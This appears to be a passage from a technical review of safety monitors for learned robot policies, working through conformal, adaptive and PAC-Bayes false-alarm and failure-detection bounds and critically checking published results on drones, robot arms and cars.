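Suppose that lengthening days shift the distribution of a robot's images by a distance of 0.001 per run, that the drift is harmless, and that the calibration set has one image from each of the last 99 runs. With equal weights, the added term is at most 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 99)/100, or 9.9 percentage points. A monitor designed for a 5% false-alarm rate could therefore have an actual rate as high as 14.9%.

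If the engineers give the latest 19 runs a weight of 1 and all older runs a weight of 0, the added term falls to 1.9 points and the bound to 6.9%. They cannot discard older runs this way at a threshold of 0.01, because a p-value that small requires weights that add up to at least 99. All 99 runs must then count fully, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 10.9%. A stricter threshold needs more data, which under drift means including older, less relevant runs.

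Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights require no estimate of the new distribution. Engineers must fix them before seeing the data, though, and the bound is useful only if the drift is small. Nobody knows the distance in the bound for real camera images, so the bound is better for choosing weights than for calculating a false-alarm rate.

Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that uses the distance between the scores instead of the full readings. If the images change in ways the score ignores, such as the colour of the grass beside the runway, the scores may hardly change. The bound also limits what a monitor can detect. A shift that moves the distribution by 0.01 can raise the chance of an alarm on any one reading by at most about two percentage points.

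### When the past few seconds matter

The bound is of little use for video. Swapping the newest frame with one from a minute earlier leaves both visibly out of place, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any false-alarm rate. Yet conformal prediction often works well on time series, and Barber and Pananjady (2025) try to explain why in *Predictive inference for time series*.

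Barber and Pananjady move whole stretches of the series instead of swapping two readings. For example, dropping five consecutive readings from a series of ten can leave readings 1 and 2 followed by 8, 9 and 10. Dropping a different five and swapping the remaining stretches can give readings 9 and 10 followed by 1, 2 and 3. If the series behaves the same way at all times and stretches separated by five readings are nearly independent, the two arrangements have nearly the same distribution, because each consists of a stretch of two readings followed by a nearly independent stretch of three. Barber and Pananjady call the total variation distance between two such arrangements a *switch coefficient*, and they use the average of these coefficients to bound the loss.

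In one illustrative series, each prediction error shares random components with the t errors before it. Prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time fell short of that rate by an amount roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration readings. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues was proportional to the square root of t/n. For a camera with t = 20 frames and n = 2,000 calibration frames, t/n is 1% and its square root is 10%, ignoring constant factors.

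For example, suppose the courtyard robot's calibration set pools all 59,400 frames from 99 trips, making the smallest possible p-value 1/59,401. If a monitor used a threshold of 0.01%, its false-alarm rate would be 1%, because a new trip is darker than all 99 others 1% of the time, and every frame of such a trip has the smallest p-value. The excess is about one percentage point, which is also the ratio of the memory, 600 frames, to the 59,400 calibration frames.

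So pooling frames does little harm at a threshold of 5%, but it does not allow very strict thresholds. The result also covers only one prediction at a time, so it does not guarantee the validity of a betting test that multiplies 600 dependent p-values from the same trip.

### Adapting with feedback

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, offers a guarantee that does not rely on probability. The guarantee concerns the share of errors over a long period and holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. However, the method requires feedback after each prediction on whether the prediction was right.

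*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict collisions. In one of the paper's two simulations, a small car drives through corridors 1.5 metres wide. At each step, a neural network predicts the car's path over the next five steps, and the monitor works out how close the car will come to a wall. It subtracts a margin for error and raises an alarm if the result is less than 0.3 metres. Five steps later, the monitor can compare the predicted distance with the actual one.

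The monitor is designed so that its margin is too small 10% of the time. It keeps a running level, which starts at 0.1, and sets the margin so that this fraction of recent prediction errors exceeds it. Each time the margin is large enough, the level rises by 0.0005 and the margin tends to shrink. Each time it is too small, the level falls by 0.0045 and the margin tends to grow. Nine successes offset one failure, so the level balances out when the margin is too small 10% of the time.

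The guarantee holds because whenever the level falls to zero, the margin becomes so large that it cannot fail, and the level has to rise again. The number of failures can therefore exceed a tenth of the steps by at most 21, whatever the data. Over 2,100 steps, that excess is one percentage point. But the car's runs last at most 200 steps, of which about 185 are monitored, so the bound permits failures in about 21% of monitored steps.

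Even a margin that meets its long-run coverage target exactly may be of little use. A margin that was infinite nine times out of ten and tiny the tenth time would meet a 90% target without using any data. More realistically, the failures may cluster at the sharp corners where collisions happen.

The table gives results for three of the shifts Lin and colleagues tested. The first two affect the corridor car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The third comes from a race track where the car meets five other vehicles instead of the one it met in training. *Recall* is the share of safety violations the monitor predicted, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that were correct.

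| Monitor | Five of 21 lidar beams missing: recall / precision | Noisy lidar: recall / precision | Five other vehicles: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Fixed conformal margin | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and retrained network | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

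The adaptive margin kept its failure rate within the theoretical bounds throughout. But with five beams missing, it failed to detect 44% of the violations, no fewer than the fixed margin did. Retraining the network on its own worst predictions reduced the number of missed violations in that case. Where the adaptive margin improved recall, it did so by raising more false alarms.

Lin and colleagues also tried a method that allows for a limited shift, measured by a distance between distributions. The estimated distance was more than 0.1 in every setting with a shift, so the method could not guarantee a 10% failure rate. The main advantage of adaptive prediction is that it does not limit the size of the shift.

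The bound applies only approximately to the alarms, because the monitor checks each prediction against the margin in force when the actual outcome is known, while the alarm depended on the margin five steps earlier. Lin and colleagues also assume that the car has exact positions for itself and all obstacles, so the feedback is always correct.

Adaptive methods suit predictions of quantities that the robot will soon measure. Huang and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that predicts the shape of the ground ahead and then walks over it. A monitor that only tests whether the distribution of images has changed gets no such feedback, because no later measurement shows whether an image came from the old distribution or a new one.

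Even a measurable quantity can be misleading once the robot acts on the alarms. If the corridor car brakes at an alarm and stops short of the wall, the measured distance will be larger than predicted. The monitor records a success and tends to reduce its margin slightly after each avoided collision.

### Letting the margin steer

Huang and colleagues use this loop between alarms and data. Their robots switch between fast and cautious motion depending on the predicted danger plus an adaptive margin. If the predictions get worse, the margin grows and the robot slows down, which usually makes its surroundings easier to predict.

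For this to work, they assume that the robot's control policy is *eventually safe*, meaning that if the margin stays large for long enough, the average error must fall below the target. A robot that can stop probably meets this condition. It is less obvious that their simulated car does, because it cannot drive slower than 20 metres per second.

The car drives on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles and predicts how close the nearest one will be three steps later. It was trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second. In the tests, Huang and colleagues also allowed higher speeds, and ended each drive at the first collision or after 40 seconds. The table shows the average duration of the drives.

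| Allowed speed in metres per second | Fast policy alone | Learned policy that receives the margin as an input | Switching between fast and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s | 32.2 s | 38.7 s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 s | 25.0 s | 37.8 s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s | 20.1 s | 34.9 s |

Part of the advantage comes from driving more slowly, at about 24 or 25 metres per second on average. But at the same collision frequency, the switching policy was also faster than rivals that used other measures of uncertainty. The learned policy made poor use of the margin, probably because the margin was always small in training and the policy never learned what a large one meant.

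The second test used a real four-legged robot that follows a marked path and estimates its position with a tracking camera. The camera's software loses track if the robot moves too fast, and it reports when this happens. A small network predicted these reports two steps ahead, and the robot adjusted its speed accordingly. The robot generally followed the path more closely than a version that used the prediction without a margin, but took slightly longer. The test had only three paths with three repetitions each.

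The feedback here is the camera software's own report, not a measurement of the robot's position. If the software lost track of the robot's position without reporting an error, the margin would shrink and the robot would speed up.

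## How are whole runs of a learned policy monitored?

Adaptive margins need quick feedback, but a robot arm folding a rope provides none, because nobody can tell whether the fold has worked until the arm has finished. Engineers therefore have to fit its monitor to normal runs beforehand. Most monitors for *manipulation*, the handling of objects by robots, now share one design. The monitor computes a score at every step, engineers use the scores from some successful runs to set a normal range, and an alarm sounds when a new run's score leaves that range.

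The monitor watches a learned *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's movements. A *generative policy* draws its next few movements at random from a learned distribution of plausible ones, so it may go around a cup on the left one time and on the right the next. A *vision-language-action policy* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl", into movements.

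Nobody can list every way a learned policy can fail, and provoking failures may damage the robot. Most of these monitors therefore set their thresholds using only successful runs.

### One number per run

A monitor with a constant threshold raises an alarm during a run if and only if the run's largest score exceeds the threshold. Calibration therefore needs only the largest score from each run, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

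Suppose engineers have n successful runs, and a new successful run is exchangeable with them. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration maxima, then by the ranking argument for conformal p-values, the new run's maximum exceeds it with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). To keep this probability at or below a limit α, the engineers set k to (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 50 runs and a 5% limit, 0.95 × 51 is 48.45, which rounds up to 49. The threshold is therefore the 49th smallest maximum, and the false-alarm rate is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. Using the plain 95th percentile, which is only the 48th smallest, is the same mistake as omitting the "+ 1" in a conformal p-value, and it allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3/51, or 5.9%.

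As with conformal p-values, the 3.9% is an average over calibration sets. If the runs are independent, the threshold from any one set has about a 28% chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 5%.

With 19 runs, the rule sets the threshold at the largest of the 19 maxima, which keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1/20. With 18 runs, k would still be 19, but there is no 19th maximum, so only an infinite threshold, which never triggers an alarm, guarantees 5%. A 1% limit requires at least 99 runs, and in general a limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1.

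These minimums matter because successful runs on a real robot take time to collect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Christopher Agia) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) both used ten calibration runs for their real-world tasks. Ten runs cannot support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%, yet Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile, and Römer and colleagues tested limits from 10% down to 1%.

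### A band that follows the task

Scores often rise and fall with the stages of a task. Suppose the score in normal runs is about 2 while the arm travels and about 8 while it grasps. A constant threshold must be above 8, so it misses a score of 6 during travel, which is three times the normal value. A time-varying threshold of 4 during travel and 10 during the grasp would detect it.

The simplest time-varying threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores at each step, taken separately. This limits false alarms at any one step, but they add up over the run. *Functional conformal prediction* avoids the problem by treating each run's whole score curve as a single observation. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, spell out a construction by Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, which works as follows:

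1. Split the calibration runs into two groups, A and B.
2. Average the scores of group A at each step to get a normal curve.
3. Choose a width pattern s(t), either constant or larger at steps where the runs in A disagree more.
4. For each run in B, divide the distance between its score and the normal curve by s(t) at every step, and keep the largest result.
5. Choose h as the k-th smallest of these numbers, with k as for a constant threshold but n counting only the runs in B.
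6. Raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds the normal curve by more than h × s(t).

Step 4 again reduces each run to one number, so the rank argument still applies. The bound is slightly conservative because an unusually low score in a calibration run also widens the band, even though only high scores trigger the alarm.

The drawback is that the runs in A do not count towards the minimum. Splitting 50 runs evenly leaves 25 in B, and a 5% limit then requires using the largest of their 25 numbers. Splitting ten runs evenly leaves five in B, which is too few for a limit below 1/6, or about 17%.

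The band also varies with elapsed time rather than with progress through the task. If a normal run reaches for the cup two seconds later than the others, the monitor compares its grasping score with the threshold for travel. Slow runs in the calibration set widen the band enough to preserve the bound, but a wider band makes failures harder to detect.

### What the bound leaves out

Both types of threshold guarantee that if a new run succeeds and comes from the same distribution as the successful calibration runs, the probability of an alarm at any point during it is at most α. The guarantee does not cover failed runs. Agia notes that bounding missed failures would require calibrating on failed runs, as some other warning systems do.

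For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs and the limit on false alarms is 5% of successful runs. The monitor may then raise up to 45 false alarms on average, but the guarantee sets no minimum on how many of the 100 failures it detects. If it detected 20 of them and raised 45 false alarms, more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

The guarantee also doesn't cover successful runs under new conditions, such as when the policy handles an unfamiliar box well. In both cases, whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on its score.

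### Do successive plans agree?

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, includes a score called STAC, short for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency". A generative policy might plan its next 16 movements, carry out the first eight and then plan again. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same moments, so they should agree if the policy is working well. A policy that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then the right, then the left again may well hit it.

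Two plans can differ just because the policy samples them at random. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the distance between the old and new distributions, for example by the maximum mean discrepancy. It adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a constant threshold. Because the total never falls, its largest value is its final one, which calibration uses from each successful run.

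In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%, and STAC detected 99% of the failures.

STAC cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently puts an object in the wrong place, because its plans agree with one another. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44%. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a network that can answer questions about images), and asks whether the task is progressing. STAC and the model together detected 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so it could not have prevented a collision. It also has no calibrated threshold, so the 5% limit for STAC doesn't apply to the combination.

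Römer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to adding up scores over the whole run, which is that the total grows with the run's length. Suppose normal plans add about 1 to the total every second, successful runs take up to 20 seconds and the threshold is 21. A failed run that continues to a 40-second time limit will cross the threshold at about 21 seconds even if its plans are no more erratic than usual. They found that the totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs last far longer than successful ones, and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly by how long the runs last.

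Results for STAC also depend on the settings. On simulated runs of PushT, a task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block into place, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Römer and colleagues got 71% on data from the same work, but they averaged over ten false-alarm limits and chose the settings for early warning as well as accuracy.

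### Scores for images and for plans

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which reduces a policy's inputs and outputs to a single score and compares it with a conformal band. One of the several scores tested, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn features of familiar camera images into random noise of a standard size. Features of unfamiliar images should end up further from zero, and the score is their squared distance from zero.

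Across the candidate scores, the best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation. That is well above chance, but the false alarm rate and the missed failure rate still add up to 48 percentage points. In the best settings, the average alarm came before a successful run would have finished.

A run can succeed despite an unfamiliar image or a brief hesitation by the policy, so FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues propose, raises an alarm only when two scores are high at the same time. The first score measures how unfamiliar the images are by comparing the outputs of two networks. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs should therefore match closely only on familiar images.

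The second score measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER draws a batch of plans and computes their *entropy*, which is low if the plans fall into a few tight clusters and high if they are scattered. Variance would be misleading because a policy that can go around a cup on either side produces plans with high variance, even though each plan is definite. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps so that one odd frame does not set off an alarm.

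Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, against 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC, and ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. On average, it raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 42% for STAC.

These results use the simple percentile threshold at each step, which has no bound for the whole run. Römer and colleagues chose this threshold and the window lengths because they scored best in their tests. Choosing them this way requires known failures, although FIPER itself needs none for training or calibration. The table shows the results for the thresholds that do have a bound.

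| FIPER threshold | Bound for whole runs | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | No | 91% | 35% |
| Functional conformal band | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |

The two thresholds with a bound raised less than half as many false alarms but missed at least three times as many failures. They also raised alarms later, after about 45% of the maximum run length.

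### Predicting what comes next

A *world model* is a network that predicts a robot's next sensor readings from recent readings and movements. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on normal runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They tried two scores, the model's prediction error and the model's uncertainty about that prediction. For each run they smoothed the score over 50 steps and kept its largest value, then set a constant threshold.

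The uncertainty score detected 95% of failures on average, the prediction error 87.5% and logpZO 91%. Ward and colleagues suggest that a prediction can be right by luck in an unfamiliar situation, while high uncertainty is less likely to arise by chance. But only nine runs failed, so each failure counts for 11 percentage points, and the uncertainty score's 4-point lead over logpZO is about a third of one failure.

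In one example, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, while the grippers still visibly held it. It also rose when the robot tried to grab a cable and gave up, a behavior that was rare in the training data but not a failure.

A technician steered the robot remotely in all these runs, so the test shows how the monitor works with a human operator, not a learned policy. Ward and colleagues did use a learned policy in simulated PushT runs, and the uncertainty was generally higher when they changed the block's colour or reduced its friction.

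Rolland and colleagues track objects to catch mistakes such as picking up the wrong cup, which image prediction has difficulty detecting because the robot's movement is normal and few pixels differ. A vision-language model finds the relevant objects in the first image, and a tracking program follows the centre of each one. The simpler of their two scores, TPC, measures how far each object strays from its path in the nearest human demonstration, and adds a penalty if objects that normally move together stop doing so. The other score, GnnT, comes from a network that predicts where the objects will go.

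The scores were compared on household and sorting tasks using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for alarms no better than chance. TPC, a geometric comparison that needs no training, beat every learned score on both collections of recordings. It reached 0.68 and 0.64, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 for GnnT and 0.22 and 0.33 for the best earlier method.

TPC uses only the centre of each object, so a cup standing upside down in the right place looks normal. It also depends on the first image, where the vision-language model missed, mislabelled or misplaced at least one object in about 6% of 341 recorded runs.

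### Learning from failures as well

SAFE, a monitor by Gu and colleagues for vision-language-action policies, uses a small network to predict from the policy's internal activity whether a run will fail. Training the network requires labeled recordings of both successful and failed runs, but the threshold is still a functional conformal band based on successful runs.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) point out that such a band may be wrong once lighting, objects or instructions change. They create such changes in advance by adding distracting objects and rewording the instructions, for example "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They then rerun the policy and use the new runs both to train the failure predictor and to set the band.

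The tests included further shifts, such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score averaged over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Policy | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
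| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE throughout, but for π0 on the real robot, both scored lower than a baseline that raises an alarm on every run. F1 favours this baseline when failures are common, and its score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of those runs failed. The average also includes strict limits at which a monitor rarely raises an alarm. Even so, SAFECAST was hardly ready for use with π0.

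Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs do not restore the conformal guarantee. At best, a band based on a mixture of ordinary and altered runs limits false alarms for new runs from the same mixture. For π0 on the real robot, the calibration data had 14 successful runs under ordinary conditions and 9 under altered ones. If the robot met only altered conditions, the false-alarm rate could be well above the limit.

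### Promised and measured false alarms

The box-closing test in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives the clearest evidence of how a shift affects a calibrated threshold. Each threshold in the table was the 95th percentile from 50 successful runs with familiar boxes, so about 5% of successful runs should have triggered false alarms.

| Score | False alarms, familiar boxes | False alarms, changed boxes | Failures detected, changed boxes |
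|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Distance of image features from those in calibration runs | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance of the policy's plans | 6% | 0% | 28% |

With familiar boxes, all three scores had false-alarm rates close to 5% or below it. With changed boxes, the feature distance set off an alarm in every successful run, because it detects that the boxes are different but doesn't measure whether the policy can handle them. STAC's false-alarm rate barely changed, although no theorem guaranteed this, apparently because a successful policy makes consistent plans whatever the box looks like.

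FIPER exceeded its false-alarm limits by more. The limits ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%, while the measured rates were 13% and 16% for the two thresholds that have a bound. Römer and colleagues describe these results as in accordance with the bound. That is generous, since each score alone should already stay within the limit, and an alarm requires both scores to be high.

Part of the excess probably comes from successful runs under changed conditions, which the bound does not cover. Another likely cause is that Römer and colleagues used the same runs to train the network that recognises familiar images and to calibrate its threshold, which makes the threshold too low. They acknowledge that their proof requires separate runs, but say that using the same runs for both worked well. When they let either score trigger an alarm, constant thresholds produced false alarms in 57% of successful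 runs, so at least one of the two scores must, on its own, have crossed its threshold in more than a quarter of them.

Ward and colleagues concede that their data violate exchangeability because lighting, wear and the operator's habits change over time. They set a 15% limit on false alarms and repeatedly split 14 normal runs at random into seven for calibration and seven for testing. The uncertainty score raised false alarms in about 12% of test runs on average, but the rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits.

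Their comparison also tests the threshold with scores drawn at random. A conformal bound should hold even for these scores, but they gave false alarms in 45% of normal runs. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of runs. The formula may also contribute, because they describe the threshold as a plain percentile. With seven runs, the plain 85th percentile is the sixth smallest of the runs' maximum scores, which allows 25% false alarms. The corrected rule uses the largest maximum and allows 12.5%, but both rates are far below the observed 45%.

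Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that they use an uncorrected percentile and that their limits are approximate. They set the width of the band using a few tens of runs. With 30 runs, a nominal 5% limit allows 2/31, or about 6.5%.

Their choice of limits matters more than this small excess. The Matthews coefficients for TPC and GnnT are averages over nominal limits from 80% to 95%, at which most normal runs would trigger an alarm at some point. This range did not favor TPC, which did best at limits of 5% to 15%. GnnT, however, became competitive only at 85% or more.

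Rolland and colleagues also measured false alarms per step instead of per run. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps, and with the limit at 99%, it flagged 10% to 15%. They conclude that the measured rates do not match the nominal ones, but the two are not comparable because the nominal rates apply to whole runs. A normal run counts as a false alarm if even one step is flagged, so 99% of runs could have false alarms while only 10% of steps are flagged.

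## How does PAC-Bayes failure prediction work?

A conformal threshold set from successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. Farid and colleagues bound both kinds of error by learning from failed runs as well. Their failure predictor is a neural network that takes the last few camera images and predicts whether the run will succeed or fail.

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), robotics researchers increasingly use PAC-Bayes bounds to certify learned policies and minimise those bounds during training. Farid and colleagues apply the theory to the program that monitors the policy, leaving the policy itself unchanged.

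### One run, one datum

The engineers draw N environments independently from one distribution, where an environment is everything outside the robot, such as the positions of the obstacles. They run the fixed policy in each environment and record the images and the outcome.

Images within a run depend on one another, so Farid and colleagues reduce each run to a single number, as methods that set whole-run conformal thresholds do. The number is 1 if the predictor raised a false alarm or missed a failure, and 0 if it was right. Independent environments give independent numbers, so theorems about ordinary classifiers apply.

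Any warning before a failure counts as correct, even one frame before a crash. The drone in the experiments takes about half a second, or ten frames, to stop. The predictor is trained to warn that far ahead, but the bound does not guarantee that the drone has time to stop. Counting warnings less than ten frames before a failure as misses would fix this without changing the proof.

### The price of learning from the data

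A network can memorise its training runs, so a PAC-Bayes bound adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty depends on how much the data influenced the choice of predictor.

The theory deals with probability distributions over predictors. The *prior* is a distribution that the engineers fix before seeing the N runs, and the *posterior* is the one they choose afterwards. Here, both give each weight of the network a bell curve with its own mean and spread. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N environments, the average error of predictors drawn from the posterior, in new environments from the same distribution, is at most

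training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior.

The proof explains both parts of the penalty. For a predictor fixed in advance, let g be the gap between its true error and its training error. The average of e^(2Ng²) over possible training sets is at most 2√N, and this bound still holds after averaging over the prior as well. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of e^(2Ng²) over the prior is at most 2√N/δ.

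The last step uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which bounds the average of any quantity under the posterior by KL plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the prior. The posterior's average of 2Ng² is therefore at most KL + ln(2√N/δ). Dividing by 2N and taking the square root gives the penalty. The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so the engineers can use the same runs to choose the posterior and to calculate its bound.

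With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.022 if KL is 0 and 0.055 if KL is 50. If the standard deviations stay the same, moving one weight's mean by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to KL, so moving 100 weights that far gives a KL of 50. Moving a million weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each would give a KL of 5,000 and a penalty of 0.5, which makes the bound nearly useless.

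Farid and colleagues therefore train the prior first, on a separate batch of runs. Training then works as follows:

1. Start the posterior at the prior.
2. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and run that predictor on the recorded images.
3. Add its error to the penalty, and adjust the means and spreads to reduce the sum.
4. Repeat until the sum stops falling, then calculate the final bound.

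An error that can only be 0 or 1 doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, so training uses a smooth measure instead, which can also penalize missed failures more heavily. The final bound uses the 0-or-1 error.

The penalty would be smaller if engineers trained one network on the first batch and only tested it on 10,000 fresh runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, would then add √[ln(1/δ)/(2N)], or about 0.015. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that the second batch can also improve the predictor.

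The guarantee covers an average over networks drawn from the posterior, so a particular network may do worse. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses a form of the theory that covers a single draw, and describes this form as far more practical for controllers.

### When never warning is the best prediction

A predictor can have a low total error and still be useless. Farid and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that reads one number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A second number is then drawn the same way, and the run fails if the sum of the two is at least c.

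With c = 1, 12.5% of runs fail. Even at the highest possible reading, the chance of failure is only one half, so a warning is never more likely to be right than wrong. The predictor with the lowest total error therefore never warns and misses every failure. With c = 0, half of the runs fail. The best predictor catches three quarters of the failures, but its total error is 25%, twice that of the predictor for c = 1. More data would not help, because both predictors already have the lowest possible total error.

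The remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the share of successful runs with a false alarm and the share of failed runs without a warning. With equal weights and c = 1, the best predictor warns whenever the reading exceeds 0.25. It warns in 94% of failed runs and raises false alarms in 29% of successful ones.

Farid and colleagues prove a *class-conditional* bound on this weighted sum, which can also bound either rate alone. The rate of missed failures is the share of failed runs that the predictor misses, so the proof divides by the probability of failure. That probability isn't known exactly, so they use a cautious lower estimate from the data.

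The division makes the penalty larger. If a quarter of 10,000 runs fail, the smallest penalty grows from 0.022 to at least 0.089, and uncertainty about the failure rate adds about another 0.07. If only 1% of the runs fail, the penalty is at least 2.2 even without that uncertainty, so the bound is useless.

Their formula does not support their remark that a given confidence level requires only a fixed number of runs with the rarer outcome. Keeping the main part of the penalty at 0.089 when 1% of runs fail takes about 8.4 million runs, including 84,000 failures instead of 2,500. They acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large training set.

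### A drone and some mugs

For the drone, Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and its bound. The predictor receives 20 depth images a second and uses the latest four. In the easier setting, obstacles are placed randomly and the drone flies mostly straight. In the harder one, the simulation hides extra obstacles behind the others, and the drone commits to a curved path based on a single view from its starting position.

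In the second task, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to lift one of three mugs. A run fails if the arm does not lift a mug or presses on it too hard before the grasp. The predictor used 5,000 environments for the prior and 5,000 for the posterior, and was tested with three versions of the policy, saved at different stages of training.

The errors in the table are total errors, meaning false alarms and missed failures together as a share of all runs.

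| Setting | Runs that fail in simulation | Bound on error | Simulated error | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |

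The bounds are within three percentage points of the simulated errors in every row. The predictors are also better than guessing. For example, a drone predictor that never warned would be wrong in 25.3% of runs with random obstacles.

For the drone, the small gap also suggests that the second batch barely changed the predictor. If the training error was close to the simulated 10.1%, the penalty was about 0.027, and the formula then gives a KL below 10. In that case, a plain test on the second batch might have given a similar guarantee.

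When failures are rare, a low bound on total error still allows a predictor to miss most of them. For the arm's best policy, an error of 8.7% of all runs could in principle mean missing 70% of the failures. The class-conditional bound addresses this by limiting the rates of missed failures and false alarms separately. In simulation, both measured rates closely followed their bounds.

In hardware tests, the drone predictor caught all 11 failures across the two settings. When a warning stopped the drone, the team repeated the trial without the predictor to see whether it would have crashed. The predictor made three mistakes, all false alarms, and two of them came in the six successful runs with hidden obstacles. Eleven failures are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a true rate as high as 24% is compatible with this result at 95% confidence.

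The drone test was also an easy one for a system trained in simulation. The simulation used recordings of the real drone's movements. During the test, a motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and software generated the depth images from their positions. The test therefore shows little about how well the predictor would work with the faults of a real depth camera.

For the arm's middle policy, the hardware error of 13.3% was slightly above the 13.0% bound. Farid and colleagues suggest the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real images as reasons. The small number of trials is enough to explain the gap, since the bound corresponds to 3.9 mistakes in 30 trials and the predictor made four, which would happen by chance about 36% of the time at the simulated error rate.

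### What counts as a new environment

The PAC-Bayes predictor does not detect distribution shift. It only classifies a run as heading for success or failure, and it may confidently predict either one in a building unlike those in its training data. Its bound holds only for new environments drawn from the training distribution, as Huang and colleagues also note. Farid and colleagues list environments outside that distribution as future work.

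The arm's simulated environments all used the same 50 mug shapes, in random sizes, colours and positions, so the bound covers new arrangements of those shapes but not new shapes. It does not cover the 18 real mugs in the hardware test. A guarantee about unseen mugs would have to treat each mug as one independent sample, and with N = 50 the penalty would be at least 27 percentage points.

### Allowing for a limited shift

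An older PAC-Bayes result could extend the bound to a shift of limited size. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) certifies the control policy itself and assumes that the KL divergence of the new distribution of environments from the old one is at most B. If c is the bound on the failure probability before the shift, the bound afterwards is the largest c′ for which

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B.

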